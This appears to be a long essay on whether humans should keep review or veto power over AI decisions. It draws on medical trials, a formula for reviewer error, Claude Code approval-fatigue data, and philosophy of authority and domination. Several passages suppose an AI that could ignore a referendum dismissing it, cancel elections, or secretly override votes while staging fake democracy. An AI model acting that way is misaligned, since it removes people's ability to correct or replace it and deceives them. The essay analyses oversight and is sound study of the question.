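
### The rise and fall of the chess team

Bentham's Bulldog argues from chess that a human veto will eventually do more harm than good, and the game's history partly supports him. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter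 more than the strength of the player.

The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, a person's choice helped in fewer positions. A human who overrules a leading chess engine today is nearly always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, almost all top-level games are now draws.

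Human reviewers were therefore useful in chess for perhaps ten or twenty years. Other fields may differ, because a chess engine gets all the relevant information from the board. The best bail judges did well by using facts the algorithm didn't have. A reviewer with such facts could remain useful for much longer, until somebody gives them to the AI.

### Doctors and stronger AI

Some of the best recent trials are in medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had GPT-4, and half had only their usual resources. Access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores, although GPT-4 scored far higher by itself. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the two groups also spent a similar amount of time per case, 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without.

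Later trials organised the cooperation more carefully. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed the cases independently. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical sources and could revise their own. They made 736 decisions in total.

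| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 86% on the wider set of questions |

In all three trials, people using AI scored lower than the AI alone, though in *From Tool to Teammate* the difference could have been due to chance. Chanda and colleagues used a fairly weak model that a clinic could run on its own computers. GPT-5 scored about 93% on a similar set of questions, so physicians reviewing its answers would have had less room to improve them.

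Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set a more realistic task in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists and asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans for some of them, with and without AI. Physicians with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but scored below several leading AI systems. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans.

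The same trial gives the best recent evidence that people have something to add. If the physicians had included every recommendation GPT-5.4 made to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. They knew useful things the AI had missed. But this gain would have required them to add their ideas to the AI's plan without rejecting any of it, which is nearly the opposite of a veto.

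AI may also compete with people as a reviewer. Wu and colleagues had AI models check one another's plans, which reduced harmful errors if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's model checking its own work, presumably because the models made different mistakes. A hospital that wants a second opinion might eventually get a better one from another AI than from a doctor.

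Trials with real patients show that AI can improve doctors' work, but they don't usually test AI by itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The AI couldn't have treated these patients without the doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients whose doctors received the warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

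In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, AI helped radiologists read the scans and sorted out which ones needed two readers. Sánchez reports that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Screening improved with less human review because the radiologists could concentrate on the scans where a second reader was most likely to matter.

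### How careful review can add errors

Human review of an AI's decisions can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, leaving 100, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294. There are now 394 errors, and the error rate has risen to about 3.9%.

In general, if the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions, then:

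error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review helps only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. When the AI is good, the reviewer has few errors to catch among thousands of correct decisions that she might wrongly change. Better detection alone would not make her useful again in this example, but several other changes would.

| Change to the example | AI errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total error rate |
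|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Review as described | 100 | 294 | 3.9% |
| She catches every AI error | 0 | 294 | 2.9% |
| She wrongly overturns only 0.5% of correct decisions | 100 | 49 | 1.5% |
| The AI errs in 10% of cases | 500 | 270 | 7.7%, against 10% without review |
| She sees only 1,000 doubtful cases, which contain 150 of the errors | 125 | About 26 | 1.5% |
| A colleague checks everything she overturns and is right 80% of the time | 120 | About 59 | 1.8% |

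If the AI errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, she breaks even when she wrongly overturns about 1% of its correct decisions. If she can't get that rate below 3%, her review reduces total errors only when the AI errs in more than about 5.7% of cases. The same thing happened in the chess story, where a human skill that had once helped became a handicap as the machine improved.

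Sending her only the doubtful cases works because most of the correct decisions never reach her, so she can't overturn them by mistake. But this requires a way to tell which cases are doubtful, and an AI that is confidently wrong won't flag its own errors. Having a colleague check her corrections works because only 100 of the 394 decisions she overturns were wrong, so even a moderately good check removes more bad corrections than good ones.

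The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a veto can be worthwhile if it prevents the worst ones. For her veto to be worthwhile, the AI errors she catches would each need to be about three times as harmful as the errors she introduces.

### Whether the reviewer still decides

The reviewer in the example disagrees with the AI too often, but many real reviewers do so too rarely. Automation bias includes both following a machine's bad advice and overlooking whatever the machine doesn't flag.

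Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because the fake AI was wrong far more often than real screening tools are and no patient's health depended on the answers.

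In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without a real AI's prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

Other studies have shown milder effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' accuracy on cases that the AI got wrong fell from 63% to 53% when they saw its answer. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations, and pathologists clearly adopted the AI's error in 0.2%. That is reassuring for patients, but the trial is a weak test of deference, because blindly following an AI that is rarely wrong causes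 very little harm.

A better test uses only the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. There were 48 of these in the trial by Chanda and colleagues, and the physicians kept their own correct answer in 31, or about 65%. They did so less often when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer (8 of 23 cases) than when they thought none did (23 of 25). The citations were meant to help physicians check the AI, but they may also have made its mistakes more convincing. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random.

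Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. People defer to advisers in general, so replacing the AI with a respected senior colleague wouldn't necessarily make a reviewer more independent.

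Deference can also be a sensible way to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that a recommendation becomes a default, and a judge or doctor may see a risk in departing from it. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice will look reckless if the defendant then hurts someone. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, apparently because it made the judge less liable for a mistake, an incentive that better training wouldn't change.

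Some reviewers barely have time to decide anything. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between the patient's diagnosis and the treatment. Cigna disputed the report's account of how its system worked. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing off on rejections without assessing the claims themselves.

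### Approving what AI agents do

Software developers now routinely review AI's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it changed files or ran commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, so they evidently exercise judgement when they have one substantial choice to make.

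Anthropic hired a research firm to test how closely people read the small requests they are asked to approve. Partway through each session with 1,053 paid testers, the firm replaced one ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

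An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing the permission requests with this check, which it made the default for many users in August. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had little to lose. A developer protecting her own company's data would probably be more careful, though perhaps not after reviewing fifty requests in a day. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

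Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They were moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic interprets this as active supervision, which seems reasonable, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

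Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, because approving every step is impractical when there are many. As a result, people review less of the work where mistakes may be harder to spot. These figures are rough, since Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers made later.

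Developers rejected plans 13 times as often as they rejected single commands. Part of the reason is surely that plans gave them more to disagree with, which is also a good reason to ask people about plans. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore produce less real judgement than asking people to make a few large decisions.

### Taking the blame

A reviewer who adds almost nothing to the decisions can still be useful to the organisation that employs them, by taking the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The person has limited control over the automated system, but the blame they absorb protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

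In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she was looking down. US accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had not designed that software to brake hard in an emergency, relying on the driver instead. A few months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

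The investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez might have prevented the crash if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and relied on her to do it perfectly. Although nobody died, the testers who missed 86% of the dangerous commands were in a similar position.

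Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation from AI, and may also be liable if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### Skills that fade

People also need to stay good at the work they review. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, for which they are out of practice.

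The most direct medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics that Sánchez discusses. Nineteen experienced doctors there began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Researchers looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

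That is a large drop for three months, but the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors might also have become less attentive without losing any skill, in which case they could recover quickly. Nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts or that it occurs in other kinds of medical work.

If the loss of skill from relying on AI lasts, human review will get worse over time even if the AI never changes. It would also be much harder to hand decisions back to people. Having doctors answer before they see the AI's view would help keep them in practice, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered first scored only three points lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and the difference could have been due to chance.

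### Decisions without an answer key

Nearly all these studies score people against a known right answer, such as whether a patient had cancer or whether a command was dangerous. Wu and colleagues scored treatment plans, which have no single correct answer, but they asked panels of specialists to judge what would help or harm the patient and told them to ignore cost. Many of the decisions that people want to reserve for humans have no known right answer because people disagree about what to aim for.

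Bail was unusually easy to study because the law told the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues note that a judge passing sentence may have several aims, such as punishment and rehabilitation, and that an algorithm often predicts only some of them. A judge who overrules the algorithm might be mistaken or might be giving more weight to an aim it ignores, and the results alone wouldn't show which.

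Even bail decisions involve a choice of values, which the researchers left out of their comparison. They held each judge's release rate fixed because it reflects how the judge weighs a defendant's freedom against the danger to others, and no data can show that 83% is the correct rate. A city could let elected officials set that rate and have the algorithm choose which defendants to release. This would remove most of the errors that Angelova and colleagues measured, and people would still decide how much risk the public should accept so that defendants can go free.

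The reviewer calculation has the same limit, because someone has to choose the aim of a decision before anyone can count errors. Suppose the AI gives the liver to the patient who would live longest, and the physician gives it to the sickest instead. Her choice counts as one of the 294 errors if the hospital defines a correct decision as the one that saves the most years of life, but as one of the AI errors she caught if she was right that urgency should matter more.

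Researchers could still measure how much AI influences a decision of this kind. benjosaur points out that different officials would reach different conclusions from the same public consultation, so a single changed outcome proves little, and researchers would need to look for a change in the range of outcomes. A government could give 100 officials the public's original replies and another 100 an AI's summary of them, then compare the policies they recommend. If the officials with the summary all favoured much the same policy while the others were divided, the AI would have had a large influence, even if every recommendation was reasonable. Somebody would then have to read the replies to find out whether the summary had helped officials see what the public wanted or had left out the replies that would have divided them.

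## Whether it matters who decides when the results are the same

Experiments can show how far AI's judgement has replaced a person's, but not whether anyone should mind. Real cases make that question hard to judge, because people who dislike the idea of rule by AI usually also expect it to go badly. A thought experiment can separate the two concerns.

Two imaginary worlds have the same laws, wealth and safety, and their people are equally happy. In the AI-run world, an AI makes the laws and settles every public question. In the human-run world, people elect legislators, who make the decisions after an AI tells them what each option would lead to. The legislators always happen to make the same choices as the AI in the other world, including the same mistakes.

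Marta farms in a valley that the government decides to flood for a reservoir. In an AI-run world, the AI makes the decision, and in a human-run world, the legislature votes for it by 60 to 40. She opposes the plan in both worlds and receives the same explanation and compensation. Does she have a complaint in the AI-run world that she doesn't have in the human-run one?

The same events happen in both worlds, but what could have happened differs. In the world where humans keep some decisions, the legislature could have spared the valley whether or not the AI agreed, if enough people had taken Marta's side. Some theories treat that unused power as very important, and others give it no weight.

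### If only results count

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. He points out that nobody asks the public to vote on which cancer treatments to develop, and that most voters know little about the things they vote on. Alexander's comparison of the state with a service provider suggests the same conclusion. On this view, Marta has no more reason to complain in one world than in the other.

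Bentham's Bulldog adds that if disenfranchising people were a serious wrong, AIs with better moral judgement than ours would know it and leave more decisions to humans. They might, but people would then govern themselves because the AIs had decided they should, and the AIs could reverse that decision.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats authority as a service. His *normal justification thesis* holds that someone normally has authority over you if following their directions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than working things out yourself would. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) illustrates this with two patients. Andy knows nothing about medicine, so his doctor, Eboo, has authority over which drug he takes. Dave is a doctor, and his mother, who recommends folk remedies, has no authority over his treatment. But Eboo might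 have authority over it, even if Dave knows slightly more medicine, because Dave's worry about his own illness could distort his judgement.

Unlike advice, an order from a legitimate authority also replaces some of a person's own reasons. If a friend advises Marta to sell the farm, she weighs the advice against her love of the place. If a legitimate authority orders her to sell, her love of the place is no longer a reason for her to weigh, because the authority should already have taken it into account.

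By Raz's test, the AI and the legislature have the same authority over Marta, since they give her the same orders. The test applies person by person and subject by subject, so it gives human governments quite limited authority. An expert on rivers, for example, might do better by trusting her own judgment about the reservoir than by deferring to the legislature. But a superintelligence would pass the test for nearly everyone on nearly everything, so the same theory could give an AI more authority than any ruler has ever had.

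Raz's "independence condition", one of his requirements in *The Service Conception*, limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a husband or a religion is probably not one of them. If an AI picked a very good husband for Marta, she would still have lost something by not choosing him herself. Raz's theory therefore reserves some personal decisions for individuals in both worlds.

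A people might have a similar reason to choose its own constitution. Raz's critics say that political authority needs a special bond between a government and the people it rules. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considers whether consent or community membership could create one. If people have reason to decide collectively as well as individually, his theory could favour the human-run world after all.

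Hershovitz thinks the doctor is the wrong model for political authority. He doesn't care whether his doctor read the research herself or asked a colleague, as long as she prescribes the right treatment. But he thinks people rightly object when a government makes decisions in secret, even good ones, because it excludes them from a debate about their own lives. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012), Rondel also argues that good results can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority.

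In an ideal democracy, Hershovitz says, citizens bind themselves, much as a couple decide together where to live. Marta could object that she didn't bind herself, since her side lost. Hershovitz calls this the problem of losers and doesn't claim to solve it. He can tell her only that she had an equal part in a decision that went against her. In the AI-run world, the AI may have considered her arguments more carefully than any legislator did, but nobody who shared her view had a vote.

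### What makes you boss?

Suppose the AI tells Marta that it should govern because it knows best. The philosopher David Estlund calls this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at knowing which, but he denies that this knowledge alone gives them the right to rule.

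Estlund made this point in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether college graduates or economists should have more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued that even if economists know best, their claim to rule fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do. In his follow-up, Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he clarified that bosses can be legitimate, but only if they have a justification that people can generally accept, leaving aside those with crazy or vicious views.

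In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Marta, who has just lost her farm by 60 votes to 40, might agree. Estlund replies that the case for democracy rests on more than numbers. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is fair and tends to do better than chance.

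For Estlund, the two worlds differ as long as reasonable people doubt that the AI knows best. They might trust its rainfall forecasts completely and still dispute how much a family farm matters compared with a city's water supply. The AI would then have a good claim to make the forecast, but not to decide between the farm and the city. This argument depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If the AI's supporters could dismiss everyone who doubted it as unreasonable, they could make its claim acceptable by definition.

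The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that expertise isn't enough to give one person power over others, and argues instead that ignorant and irrational voters shouldn't have such power. A supporter of AI rule could borrow this argument, but it is only a reason to take power away from people, not to give it to the AI. It also doesn't apply to the human-run world, where the people choose as well as the AI does.

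In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) rejects rule by experts on more practical grounds. Obeying an expert is meant to make up for one's own poor judgement, so it helps only if one can tell who the expert is. In politics, citizens disagree about who the experts are nearly as much as they disagree about policy. Marta could check an AI's record on predicting floods, but she could not learn from such a record whether the AI weighs farms against cities correctly.

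Viehoff accepts experts in government, but he separates choosing them for offices that already have authority from a duty to obey someone because she is an expert. If voters elect an excellent economist as finance minister, people owe her obedience because of her office, and would owe the same to a mediocre successor. An AI could also be chosen for its expertise and obeyed because of its office.

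### Consent and representatives

Zhou's "I do not consent" belongs to an older tradition. John Locke argued that no adult is naturally subject to anyone else's commands, so a government needs the consent of the people it rules. But hardly anyone has ever given that consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. Locke thought that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried onto a ship against his will accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

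Marta never consented to either government, so on a strict consent theory neither has any authority over her. Each would have authority if she had freely agreed to it. The theory gives a reason to condemn an AI that took power without asking, but no special reason to object to government by AI.

The philosopher A. John Simmons uses an example that closely resembles the two worlds. One state annexes part of another without asking the inhabitants and then governs them justly. Simmons thinks the new government still lacks the right to rule. People who care mainly about results can reply that real annexations nearly always bring violence and injustice, and that those are what people object to. Similarly, someone who recoils from the AI-run world may be picturing an AI that later turns cruel, which the thought experiment rules out.

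Anna Stilz looks for a middle position. She thinks institutions must in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them, or those people will come to feel that large parts of their lives are outside their control. The AI-run world could meet this condition if its people endorsed the arrangement, and the human-run world could fail it if it included a national minority that had never accepted the state.

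Bentham's Bulldog's comparison with elected representatives resolves worries of this kind only if voters can still dismiss the AI. Suppose the AI has to stand for election every four years, against humans and other AIs, and leaves office if it loses. Marta can vote against it because of the reservoir. The answer to Estlund's question is then that the voters made it boss. If the AI cancels all future elections, that answer soon no longer holds.

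Some real cases fall in between. US Supreme Court judges can serve for life, and voters can't sack a central banker whose interest rates they dislike. But elected legislatures created most of these powers and can change many of them, and Congress can remove a judge for serious misconduct. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that children can't vote and that few people object. But children can vote once they grow up, while adults in the AI-run world would never gain a say in decisions.

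The comparison with representatives therefore supports electing an AI to a job with a fixed term, but not a handover.

One democratic complaint, that some people have power others lack, may even favour the AI-run world. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. Their country was rich and safe, but they would have had a complaint even if men had voted exactly as the women would have, partly because men had a vote and women didn't. In the AI-run world, no human has a vote that Marta lacks. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that much of what people resent about being under someone's power is being that person's inferior. If the AI isn't a person, and nobody secretly controls it, Marta may have fewer superiors there than under an elected legislature.

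### A kind master

Philip Pettit gives the most direct reason to prefer the human-run world. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Pettit later illustrated the idea with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora can do almost anything she likes, but only because her husband, Torvald, allows it. The law and customs of the time let him forbid whatever he chooses.

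In the AI-run world, Marta is in Nora's position. The AI has used its power exactly as a good legislature would have, but Pettit objects to the power itself, so equal results don't answer his objection.

A defender of the AI could say that it is incapable of mistreating anyone. Torvald's friends might say the same of him, and Pettit would reply that Nora does not control her master's good character. But if people chose an AI's values, and could inspect and correct them, its good conduct would be more like a constitutional limit than a husband's temperament. If they lost the ability to correct it, they would be relying on its kindness.

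Pettit also thinks that only agents can dominate people, so a flood that ruins Marta doesn't dominate her. If the AI is a complicated tool with no aims of its own, it doesn't dominate her either, though anyone who controls it might. An AI that makes plans and responds to opposition seems enough like an agent for the objection to apply.

A power to dismiss the AI might remove the objection. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state can govern people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it, and if their control works in practice and doesn't depend on the government's willingness to go along with it.

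Suppose the constitution of the AI-run world lets citizens dismiss the AI by referendum. If the AI could ignore the result and obeys only because it is well behaved, the citizens are in effect asking its permission. Kokotajlo would call this a trust handoff, and it doesn't answer Pettit's objection. The power to dismiss the AI would also mean little if nobody else could keep the water and electricity running, or if voters learned everything they knew about the AI from the AI. If only a board of twelve people could dismiss it, the board would be Marta's master, even if the AI no longer was.

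Elected governments depend on goodwill too, since an army could refuse to accept an election result. But a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse, whereas ten thousand copies of one AI might all make the same choice. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that enough of a person's fellow citizens could always gang up on them, so nobody can be entirely free from domination in Pettit's sense. If he is right, domination must be a matter of degree, and an AI that people could easily remove might dominate them less than an entrenched human elite does.

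If people could really dismiss the AI, that would answer most of Pettit's objection, but it would also change the thought experiment, because people would then be deciding who governs, which is arguably the most important political decision. To be able to use that power in practice, they would need control over the use of force, independent sources of information, and enough skill to manage without the AI for a while. They could then leave much of ordinary government to it.

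### When nobody deserves the blame

Suppose a government run by AI and one run by humans make the same mistakes. The courts under each wrongly imprison ten people a year, and later release and compensate them all equally. Human judges make the errors in one world, and AI makes them in the other.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a new problem for assigning responsibility. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, but a machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It also makes little sense to blame the machine.

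Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Like Human Rights Watch later, he found nobody who could fairly be blamed, and he thought that punishing a machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

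This makes less difference in the courts than it first seems to. Most of the ten wrongful convictions in the human-run world may be honest mistakes, for which nobody deserves blame either. The two worlds clearly differ only when a judge was careless or corrupt, because the prisoner then has someone to be angry with and the state can punish that judge. In the AI-run world, the state can pay compensation and correct the AI. It could also punish anyone who knowingly installed a faulty system, but after eighty years of AI government they might all be dead.

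John Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important. The donor liver is an example, since two patients will go without it whoever decides. A physician who makes a defensible choice may still feel guilty for years, whereas nobody has to carry that guilt if an AI chooses.

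Some evidence suggests that who decides matters to people. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had generally made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. The American parents expressed more negative feelings about it. If handing over such choices makes people happier, that happiness is itself a result, so the AI-run world has slightly better results.

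But someone has to decide how much urgency and years of life should count in allocating scarce organs, and that choice is tragic too. People who make it keep some of the guilt, whereas if AI makes it, people may stop noticing that anyone has lost anything. Guilt can also be useful, because a president who expects to live with the deaths may hesitate before ordering an attack, and few people would want to relieve her of that burden. The argument from responsibility therefore most strongly supports keeping humans in charge of killing and punishment, and it may favour AI for allocating organs.

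### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the lawyers Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) propose a reason to keep human judges that doesn't depend on blame. They expect the usual argument, that humans catch machines' mistakes, to "wear thin" as AI improves, and they base their own case on *role-reversibility*. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a defendant today, for example, could be a defendant next year. By this standard, courts should not use AI judges until AIs can themselves be put on trial.

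In the human-run world, the legislators who flooded Marta's valley could lose their own homes to the next reservoir. The AI may have understood Marta's loss perfectly, but it was never at risk of suffering it because it has no home.

Real judges, too, are often unlikely to face the charges they hear. A wealthy judge of sixty is very unlikely ever to be charged with shoplifting, and can't be charged with it as a juvenile. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles could be reversed in "a meaningful sense", and most judges can probably meet that requirement. But the less likely the reversal is, the less it seems to separate a human judge from a machine.

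In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, judges who knew that the law could never be applied to them might become careless or cruel, but an AI that is careful and humane anyway may not need that discipline. Both worlds have equally good courts, so on this view there is no difference between them.

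In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that no machine could ever show mercy. Suppose a mother of three steals money to pay her rent, and a human judge in one world and an AI judge in the other halve her sentence for the same reasons. They would say that only the human judge showed her mercy. That may well be true if mercy means leniency from someone who could have been in her place. But she goes home on the same day in either world, so they need to persuade her that mercy is worth having in addition to the shorter sentence. Some people would find that obvious, while others would find it hard to see what she missed by having an AI judge.

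The role-reversibility argument mainly supports having humans keep decisions that impose something on a particular person, above all criminal verdicts and sentences. It could plausibly extend to conscription, since a legislator's own children may have to fight.

### The main characters

The best-known fictional version of the AI-run world is the Culture, a civilisation invented by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The series began in 1987 and runs to eight or nine novels, according to Strange Horizons (2014). Superintelligent Minds run the Culture's large ships and habitats. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have nearly anything they want.

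Yudkowsky criticised the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) with a comparison much like the one between Marta's two worlds. He asks readers to imagine a world with the same technology, wealth, freedom and length of life, but without any Minds "to usurp the role of main character". He then asks whether they wouldn't prefer that world if they could have either. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, while the four children who supposedly help to save Narnia are "just along for the ride".

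The Culture's citizens justify their comfortable lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that a Mind could do that work better and faster, so the humans are only playing at it. He thinks people need to be needed. He doesn't want to ban superior minds for ever. He would like humans to grow more intelligent over time and then decide for themselves what other beings to create.

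This objection doesn't clearly favour the human-run world, because giving humans the final say would not necessarily keep AI from overshadowing them. In that world, legislators vote, but they live alongside an AI that could do their job just as well and might make all the scientific discoveries. Yudkowsky might prefer an AI that quietly ran the courts and guarded the borders but left science, art and exploration to people.

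One of his readers objected that the Culture's people do need the Minds, because ambitious humans have wrecked every civilisation so far. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will do so first and surpass everyone else. A separate post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, reads the Culture's humans as a manipulated population. If that is right, the Culture isn't a fair example of equal results, because its people are worse off than they think.

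In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experience they liked, such as the feeling of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had done them.

Nozick's experience machine could have a political version. Suppose the AI holds elections and lets a parliament debate, then ignores the votes and enacts its own decisions. Nobody finds out because its decisions always match the votes. These citizens feel exactly as people in the human-run world do, so anyone who thinks they have lost something must agree with Nozick that feelings aren't all that matters. But in the original AI-run world, the AI deceives nobody. Marta knows who governs, and her friends and work are real, so Nozick's argument counts much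 more clearly against fake democracy than against open rule by AI.

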